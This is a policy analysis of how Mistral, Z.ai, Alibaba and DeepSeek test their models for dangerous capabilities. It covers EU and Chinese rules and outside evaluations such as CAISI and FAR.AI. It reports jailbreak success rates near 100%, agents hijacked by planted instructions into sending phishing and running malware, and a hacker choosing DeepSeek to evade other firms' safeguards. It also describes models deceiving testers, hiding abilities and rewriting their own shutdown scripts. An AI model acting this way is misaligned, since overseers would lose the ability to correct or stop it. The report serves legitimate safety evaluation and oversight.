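An earlier test found similar weaknesses in two Mistral models that read images as well as text. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) described Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B as 40 times more prone than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and 60 times more prone to produce material on the sexual exploitation of children. These ratios alone don't show how often the models failed. Forty times the rivals' failure rate would be 4% if the rivals failed once in 1,000 attempts, but 80% if they failed once in 50. Enkrypt AI also sells protection against such failures, though its finding is consistent with the later results on Large 3.

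These scores measure Mistral's safeguards and don't show what testing the company did. Mistral may have found the same weaknesses itself and accepted them because anyone who downloads the weights can remove refusals with further training.

### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default one. A developer that doesn't sign still has the legal duties but must show compliance another way.

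Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the third, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this class currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET also says that the Act is vague about what assessing such risks involves in practice, and that the Code is meant to spell this out.

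The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts, requires much of what the leading labs do. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing. The methods can include question sets, red-teaming, uplift trials and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw in order to study it. The results must be valid and reproducible.

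When testers try to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, they have to match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. For an open-weight model, they should also account for attackers who retrain it. Testers must also guard against a model that hides its abilities.

The chapter also requires qualified independent evaluators, unless the developer's model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must give evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test questions and results without permission.

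Most of the resulting paperwork goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers send it a Model Report, which describes the model and its tests, includes any external evaluators' reports and justifies the release. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and keep detailed records for ten years. The Code calls for public summaries of the safety framework and Model Report only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and developers may remove sensitive details. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires public summaries at deployment.

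Signing the Code has not gone together with publishing a safety framework:

| Developer | Code of Practice | Own safety framework public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | No |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | Yes |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No public position | No |

### Whether the safety chapter covers Mistral's models

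A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the weights a model uses at each step, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, so it would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion)). Medium 3.5 is smaller but uses all of its 128 billion parameters at every step, so it would pass after about 13 trillion.

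Large developers now commonly train on more than 15 trillion tokens, so Medium 3.5 is probably over the threshold, and Large 4 may be. The estimate leaves out some later stages of training, which would raise the totals for both models. Mistral's card for Medium 3.5 does not give the number of tokens, so outsiders can't confirm the estimate. Open weights don't remove the safety duties, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

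The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had already applied for a year, but developers faced no fine for ignoring them during that time.

### Little testing, or testing that only the regulator sees

Mistral may have done little testing of the kind this chapter describes, or it may have tested its models properly and reported only to the AI Office, as the Code largely permits. If its models are below the threshold, it did not have to send the AI Office a Model Report, and signing the safety chapter is weak evidence that it ran any tests.

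Mistral may be testing privately. It signed all three chapters of the code, and it would have taken a legal risk in its home market by signing if it planned to ignore the most demanding one. Its work on Large 4 and Shieldstral also shows that it could carry out at least part of a testing programme.

But it seems more likely that Mistral has done little testing. If it had tested its flagship model and found it harmless, it would have good reason to publish the result, since it sells to banks, manufacturers and governments that care about risk. The other companies that signed the safety chapter have all published something, so the Code evidently doesn't prevent it. If private tests had shown that a model was dangerous, Mistral would have needed a strong justification for releasing the weights. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral released them without tamper-resistant safeguards.

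Mistral's failure to publish a safety framework in the two years after Seoul reflects its priorities more than its capacity. METR (2025) offers a free template, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. Setting sensible thresholds takes expertise, but a company that trains trillion-parameter models can spare a few people to write a first version. A missing virology evaluation is harder to interpret, because the company may not employ anyone who could design one.

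Further evidence would help to decide between the two explanations. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an entry for a Mistral model would show that the safety duties applied to it. A published summary of a Model Report would be stronger evidence, especially if it gave the dates of the tests, since a company can test a model months after releasing it. An outside evaluator such as SecureBio or Irregular could confirm that it had worked on a Mistral model before launch. Names of specialists in biology or offensive security, or job advertisements for them, would show whether the company has the people to run such tests.

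### Mistral's case

Mistral's leaders don't accept the main reason for these tests. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said in 2026 that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". He argued that some large companies exaggerate such fears to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. In 2024 he called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence for its claims, including the claim that language models can help make bioweapons. He also rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, saying that he is an atheist and that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God".

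Mensch is right that large companies can gain from expensive rules. A month of expert red-teaming costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it takes up more of a small developer's budget. But that cost can't explain why Mistral has published no dangerous-capability tests at all. Public benchmarks are cheap to run, and xAI published scores on several of them when its safety team had two or three people.

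His doubts about bioweapons were more reasonable in 2024 than they are now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since released models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would seriously help an attacker. Anyone who still thinks the evidence is thin has a reason to run an uplift trial, and Mistral could run one on its own models.

Mensch considers AI's influence on how people think and vote the biggest risk in the near future. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tested for this, but Mistral has published no such test for Large 3.

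Mistral's argument for open weights is mostly about control. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. That fear is realistic, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. No government can switch off a model that a European company runs on its own computers. Mistral can't either, so it has to find any dangers before release, as Meta had to with Llama 4. People downloaded Medium 3.5 more than 90,000 times in one month, and others have published at least 13 retrained versions.

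Mistral also holds that whoever deploys a model is responsible for what they do with it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it builds military applications around European sovereignty while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them. This position makes sense for ordinary business use, since a bank knows its customers and can add filters such as Shieldstral, while Mistral can't see what happens on the bank's computers. But someone planning an attack will not install a filter, and few customers have the specialists to test whether a model gives sound advice on pathogens, which Mistral could do once, before release, for all of them.

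## Z.ai, Alibaba and other Chinese developers: safety teams built for content rules

Chinese developers have to test their models before offering them to the public. The rules set the number of test questions and the pass mark, which makes them much more specific than the European code that Mistral signed. But the tests check a model's output for content such as incitement to separatism or insults to an ethnic group, so a developer can pass them without finding out whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

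### The tests before a public launch

A company whose AI service could shape public opinion in China has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The tests for this filing come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

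| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
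| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors in medical advice | 20 |

The developer writes at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke risky answers and updates them every month. Before any filtering, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The must-answer set covers subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse every sensitive question. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the filing assessment uses 1,000 questions from the main bank and 300 from the must-refuse set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those 300.

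An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on one risk. As few as 20 of the 2,000 questions may cover a given risk in the last three groups, so a model that answered all 20 badly would lose one percentage point. If the regulator added biological weapons to the list with the same 20-question minimum, a model that helped with every question about them could still pass.

For now, none of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. Some dangerous answers might still count as failures, because the list includes promoting terrorism, endangering national security and anything else the law prohibits. But a model that refuses a question about nerve agents passes that question, whether or not it could have answered correctly.

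The standard also does not clearly cover companies that post model weights for download, because it defines a provider as someone who offers a service through a chat window, a programming interface or something similar. Even if such a company has filed its own chatbot, anyone who downloads the model can train away the refusals it needed to pass.

CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

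### The staff these rules call for

Under the standard, a developer must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The developer must also build classifiers that cover all 31 risks. It may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". For each type of training data, such as text or images, people must check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of those must be clean.

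Data labellers must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and someone else must review their work. Once the service is running, the company also needs monitoring staff, in proportion to its size, to follow national policy and analyse complaints.

This work requires lawyers, content reviewers and engineers who can train classifiers, but not virologists or vulnerability researchers. A keyword filter flags the word "anthrax" whether the protocol containing it is correct or useless.

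The incentives probably matter as much as the job descriptions. A company can't expect to launch its chatbot if it fails the content tests, but running a biology evaluation doesn't help it launch. A manager with money for five more safety staff therefore has a good reason to hire people who can help with the filing.

Some of this work carries over. Developers have to repeat their safety assessment after important updates, check their models for backdoors and watch for malicious instructions in what users type. A company that already runs thousands of questions through every new version could add a public benchmark such as WMDP within days, but it would still lack people to judge what a high score meant.

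### Guidance on weapons, hacking and loss of control

Chinese officials have written about the larger dangers in non-binding documents. In September 2025 they released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which added misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks in the 2024 version. The framework includes a scheme for grading risks that regulators are supposed to adapt to their own sectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a significant evolution that kept the Communist Party's focus on content. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called the new version a "major leap" because its core aim had become keeping the technology under human control.

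In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which goes further than the previous version. It describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns of agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

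These are much the same dangers the leading labs test for. But the framework is not mandatory, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen expects it to work as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

TC260 could become stricter about hacking and biology. In February 2024 it published a technical document on content, and 14 months later the government issued a national standard based on it, which the committee also oversees. If hacking or biology got a similar standard, with a required number of test questions and a pass mark, developers would have to find people who could write the questions.

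Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and several partners released a revised set of industry commitments, adding the prevention of frontier AI risks to the December 2024 version. The academy planned to work with signatories to implement the commitments through disclosure and testing, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025).

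### Z.ai's Safety Center

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It was the only Chinese developer to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in spring 2026, and the only developer from any country to give a number for its safety staff. It named one team, the Safety Center, with more than ten full-time-equivalent technical staff.

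The Institute had asked companies about their teams doing technical safety research, including dangerous-capability evaluations, and asked them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term work. Z.ai listed only product safety work, such as preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and running an "online safety controller". These are roughly the skills the national standard calls for. The count covers researchers and engineers, so any content reviewers and data labellers would be additional.

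More than ten people is a fair number for this purpose, several times as many as xAI's dedicated team had in 2025. Yet xAI published virology and hacking scores, so whether a company runs dangerous-capability evaluations depends less on headcount than on what managers ask the team to do.

Z.ai said it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations, whereas Google DeepMind could not say this of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before release, Z.ai had also trained its model to excel at dangerous tasks in one area, deception and autonomy, but not in biology, chemistry, hacking or persuasion. Its testing therefore went somewhat beyond the product safety work it listed for its team. It left blank the questions about how much access and time outside evaluators had before release, as expected if no outsider had tested the model.

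It also reported a full set of emergency measures, including a round-the-clock duty roster, a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. These would help if something went wrong with Z.ai's own service, but not with downloaded copies of its open-weight models.

Z.ai had no published safety framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain. The Institute's reviewers wrote that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks, though they also found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

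### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.3

When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, it presented the model's growing independence purely as progress. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) opened with results on eight benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web research and tool use, none of which tested safety. In one benchmark, the model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and finished with $4,432, the best result for an open model. The team treated this as evidence of long-term planning. A safety tester would also want to know how the model behaved during the run, for example whether it lied to suppliers.

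Six months later, on August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real flaws, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested.

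Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes him and reports that Z.ai added safeguards against malicious requests and limited the most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners. Those partners tested the model during the two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

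Two weeks is not much shorter than the longest pre-release access outside evaluators had to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But before the testing was finished, Z.ai had already fixed the length of the delay, so it apparently expected to publish the weights whatever the partners found. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model afterwards.

The delay may have helped defenders more than it reduced the model's danger. On the same day, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. A downloaded copy of the model can't exploit flaws that are repaired before the weights come out. Z.ai argued that an open world needs "an open shield". For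 example, the AI platform Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping.

Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 also shows that it has security specialists somewhere in the company, since it built training environments for hacking, measured the results and managed thousands of vulnerability reports. It had not mentioned any such specialists in its answer about safety teams. There is no comparable sign of specialists in biology, and Z.ai gave hacking as the only reason for the delay.

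### A framework that Z.ai helped to write

In November 2026, three Z.ai employees and five people from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which recommends much broader testing than Z.ai had described in the survey. Under the framework, a developer should attack its own model before release in the ways a well-equipped adversary would, by retraining it, editing its weights or merging it with other models. It should then compare the result with what existing models offer, and test again whenever the training data, tools or release method change significantly. Auditors should get full access to the weights.

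Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

These recommendations are demanding when applied to Z.ai's own release. They call for the most intensive testing and a third-party audit if a model exceeds the best closed models, and for standardised evaluations if it only matches them. GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on one hacking benchmark and trailed them on another, so it was close to the threshold for the stricter testing. The guide cites the release as a good example of staged access, but it does not name the security partners, give their results or report whether anyone retrained the model to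 see how well the new safeguards held.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off the guide's list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a weak reason, because their other arguments apply to loss of control as well. If a model starts to misbehave in a company's own service, the company can see it and switch the model off, but it can do neither for a copy that someone has downloaded.

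The guide makes recommendations for developers in general and is not Z.ai's own safety policy, but the company has now put its name to a description of good testing that is stricter than anything it has published about its own models. In the survey, Z.ai had not reported retraining a model for hacking and biology. Results from doing this with its next flagship would show whether it has the staff to do what it recommends.

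### Alibaba and the companies that helped draft the standard

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, did not answer the survey, so there is no figure for its safety staff. The Future of Life Institute describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, with the Qwen team handling the model itself and the security team working across the company. The national standard has a similar split, with one chapter on the model and another on the service around it.

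One advantage of the arrangement is that a large internet company already employs people who fight fraud and abuse. The risk is that neither the model team nor the security team catches a dangerous ability. The model team may see a high score in chemistry as good news, and a security team that watches for abuse on Alibaba's own service can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

The Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The content rules don't require this disclosure, so someone at the company must have understood why the behaviour mattered and got permission to publish. But Alibaba hasn't published a safety framework, so readers can't tell how much misaligned behaviour would lead it to delay a model.

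Alibaba Cloud also helped draft the national standard on content, along with DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Ant and others. These companies therefore had people who knew the content tests well enough to help write them. Their role is little evidence of how they test for weapons or hacking risks, since drafting the standard required no knowledge of either.

### Chinese institutes that test for frontier risks

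Some Chinese researchers do run the kinds of test that the content rules leave out, many of them at institutes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has the best-documented programme. For each risk, it sorts models into three zones divided by a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line shows early warning signs and needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line poses an unacceptable risk. To draw the lines, the laboratory considers where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible.

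*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the laboratory's first report, covered seven risks: hacking, biology and chemistry, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No recent frontier model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

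Those results are now old, and a hacking rating from July 2025 does not apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai considered too capable to release immediately. The laboratory updated its work in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which adds harder hacking scenarios and tests whether models can persuade other models. It also studies agents that drift into unsafe behaviour as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce the risks. The update covers five of the original seven risks and leaves out biology and chemistry, where Chinese companies have also published least.

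*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance for evaluating frontier risks. The institute's dean, Yi Zeng, co-wrote the paper and sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's index.

Institutes can replace more of a company's testing in China than in the United States, because so many Chinese models have open weights. An outside team can retrain such a model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings without asking permission, whereas evaluators of a closed model depend on the access the developer gives them. For an open model, the Shanghai laboratory could in principle do nearly all the capability testing that the developer could.

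An outside institute can test a model before release only if the developer shares it early. Once the weights are public, a bad result can no longer stop the release. Outsiders also can't see the training data or watch dangerous abilities develop during training, as Meta's testers did with Muse Spark. The institutes' reports show that China has people who can test for deception, hacking and self-replication, so a Chinese developer that wanted such tests before a launch could find help within the country.

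## DeepSeek: models tested mainly by outsiders

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It has since published one detailed account of its own safety tests. Those tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but not how much the answers would help an attacker. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of DeepSeek's models comes from governments and researchers who tested them after release.

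### The safety report on R1

DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. The company added some of the safety detail because reviewers asked for clarification, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek tested R1 both on its own, which is how people download it, and behind the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. The filter searches each user's question for keywords. If it finds one, another DeepSeek model, V3, checks the conversation against 11 rules and decides whether to withdraw the answer. The rules forbid advice on hacking, weapons and controlled biochemicals, among many other things.

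For the company's own test set, staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm, including gambling and threats to national security. English translations brought the total to 1,120. Staff then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched human ones in more than 95% of a sample.

| DeepSeek's test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
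|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| HarmBench (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Safety score in 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 75.2% |

DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing its jailbreak results, which are the most striking. The filter worked mostly by blocking answers, and R1 with the filter rejected 87% of the jailbreak questions. DeepSeek blamed R1's poor HarmBench score without the filter on copyright, because the model would write out song lyrics on request. Copyright can't explain the jailbreak results, which cover all 28 kinds of harm.

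DeepSeek also wrote that R1 handled questions about crime exceptionally well. Its answers to them were unsafe 6.6% of the time with the filter and 28.9% without it, the second-worst unfiltered rate among the four groups of harms. tech360.tv quotes the company's advice that developers who use open models should add similar controls.

The report contains no dangerous-capability evaluation. The tests resemble the content checks that Chinese regulators expect, and both need people who can write questions, build filters and check translations.

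The report also came almost eight months after R1's release. Some of the work was certainly done after the release, since the report compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched a month after R1, and takes other scores from a public leaderboard as it stood in April. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero for disclosing risk evaluations at release, for naming outsiders who tested the model beforehand, and for publishing risk thresholds.

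### Unpublished tests and an unknown team

DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it has published. Chang and Hsiao relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). MEXC attributed the story to a person familiar with the matter and added that the tests had focused on self-replication and offensive hacking. The reports don't give the results or dates of the tests or identify the models, and DeepSeek did not comment.

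The story is plausible. Hacking tests need engineers and computing power, which DeepSeek has, and several of the tests are free to download. Chang and Hsiao suggest that Beijing's caution leads Chinese companies to keep such findings confidential, which would explain why DeepSeek has not published any. But a report of tests without details, like the 2025 assurance that xAI had tested Grok 4, provides almost no information about testing capacity.

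The Future of Life Institute found no published tests in any of its five risk areas for V4, DeepSeek's flagship in 2026. It also found no account of elicitation and no uplift trial, the same results as for Mistral Large 3. The institute considered evidence up to June 3, 2026.

DeepSeek did put effort into other evaluations. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company compared V4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese writing, including 527 report-writing tasks, and thanked testers for feedback on the models' capabilities. So it had people to run large comparisons to find out whether customers would like the product.

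The size of DeepSeek's safety team is unknown. The company did not answer the Institute's survey, and neither the safety report nor the press accounts give a number.

### The American government's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested DeepSeek's models at least twice. The first evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

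NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

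CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A critic could suspect the agency of choosing tests that DeepSeek would fail.

On jailbreaks, though, DeepSeek's own report supports the main finding that its model was far easier to misuse than the American ones. Weeks earlier, it had reported that R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak questions, close to CAISI's 94% for the newer version. The American models gave unsafe answers to between 12% and 30% of jailbreak questions in DeepSeek's test, compared with 8% in CAISI's, so CAISI's figure may be too low.

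The second evaluation, CAISI (2026), covered V4 Pro and appeared on May 1. It measured capabilities only, and reports nothing about jailbreaks, hijacking or weapons. On average V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, but the gap varied a lot by subject:

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% | 46% |
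| PortBench (software engineering, private) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| FrontierScience (expert scientific reasoning) | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 96% | 91% |

The hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the challenges, but it suggests that V4 was well short of the models that worried security experts that spring. The science scores are less comforting, because V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6, a model from one of the leading labs. Its overall lag is therefore weak evidence about whether it could help with a biological weapon. Better evidence would require tests of laboratory troubleshooting and attack planning like Meta's, and CAISI did not report any.

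CAISI's method was sounder than the tone of its 2025 announcement might suggest. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result with little political use. Its most useful finding was that V4 looked closer to the newest American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish than on CAISI's set. DeepSeek's benchmarks put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

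### Tests of V4's safeguards

Ten days later FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, covered one of the areas CAISI had left out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under three kinds of jailbreak it complied with 98% to 100% of them, depending on the subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers too incoherent to be useful.

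The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest used a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying jailbreaks already in circulation, which requires no biology expertise and very few staff.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official interface for developers, so the company could have filtered their requests. Their result is hard to reconcile with the 4.3% in the safety report. The filter may cover only the chatbot, or DeepSeek may have changed it since R1. The tests also differ, because DeepSeek paired questions with jailbreaks at random while FAR.AI picked attacks that worked. Whatever the reason, the 2025 figure doesn't show how well V4 was protected. FAR.AI did not run the same attacks on other companies' models, so its result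 can't show whether V4 did worse.

At least one hacker seems to have chosen DeepSeek for autonomous cyberattacks because other companies' controls blocked this kind of use, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The attacks that the AI ran by itself failed at login barriers because of DeepSeek's limited ability rather than its safeguards, and the hacker broke in by conventional methods instead.

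AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

DeepSeek then paid for an outside assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26, covers a version of V4 whose name suggests it dates from August 13. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to review, revise or veto the findings. Those are better terms than OpenAI gives its evaluators, who need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from before release.

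ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The rate for a downloaded copy run without added filters should be closer to 40%. DeepSeek commissioned the test and let the evaluator publish an embarrassing result, which is a good reason to trust the arrangement.

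### What open weights change

Open weights give outside testers some advantages. CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud hardware, so DeepSeek never saw the questions in CAISI's private benchmarks and could not train a later model on them. Researchers can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, test it for as long as they like, and repeat an old test years later on the same version.

Open weights are less of an advantage for testing jailbreaks than they look, because anyone with an account can test what a closed model refuses. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a FAR.AI biosecurity test that didn't need the weights. It used the same automated attacker on 14 models, including V4 Pro and closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

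Closed and open-weight models differ most in what happens after someone finds a problem. If FAR.AI breaks a closed model, the company can block the attack that day for every user. DeepSeek can do the same on its own service, but it can't patch or recall copies already downloaded. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January by the time CAISI published its first evaluation.

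A dangerous-capability result that comes after release is mostly useful as a warning. Defenders can prepare for what the model makes possible, businesses can add filters, and DeepSeek can make different decisions about its next model. If the model is closed, such a result can also lead the company to withdraw it.

### Whether public scrutiny can replace testing before release

In a 12-page policy summary on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek argued in its defence that openness lets outsiders examine its models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether a system is risky without a norm of publicly sharing this sort of information. Readers have to take a closed lab's word for its results, because the lab chooses and grades its own tests and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can check DeepSeek's claims themselves,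 and CAISI's correction of V4's benchmark results shows why such checks are important.

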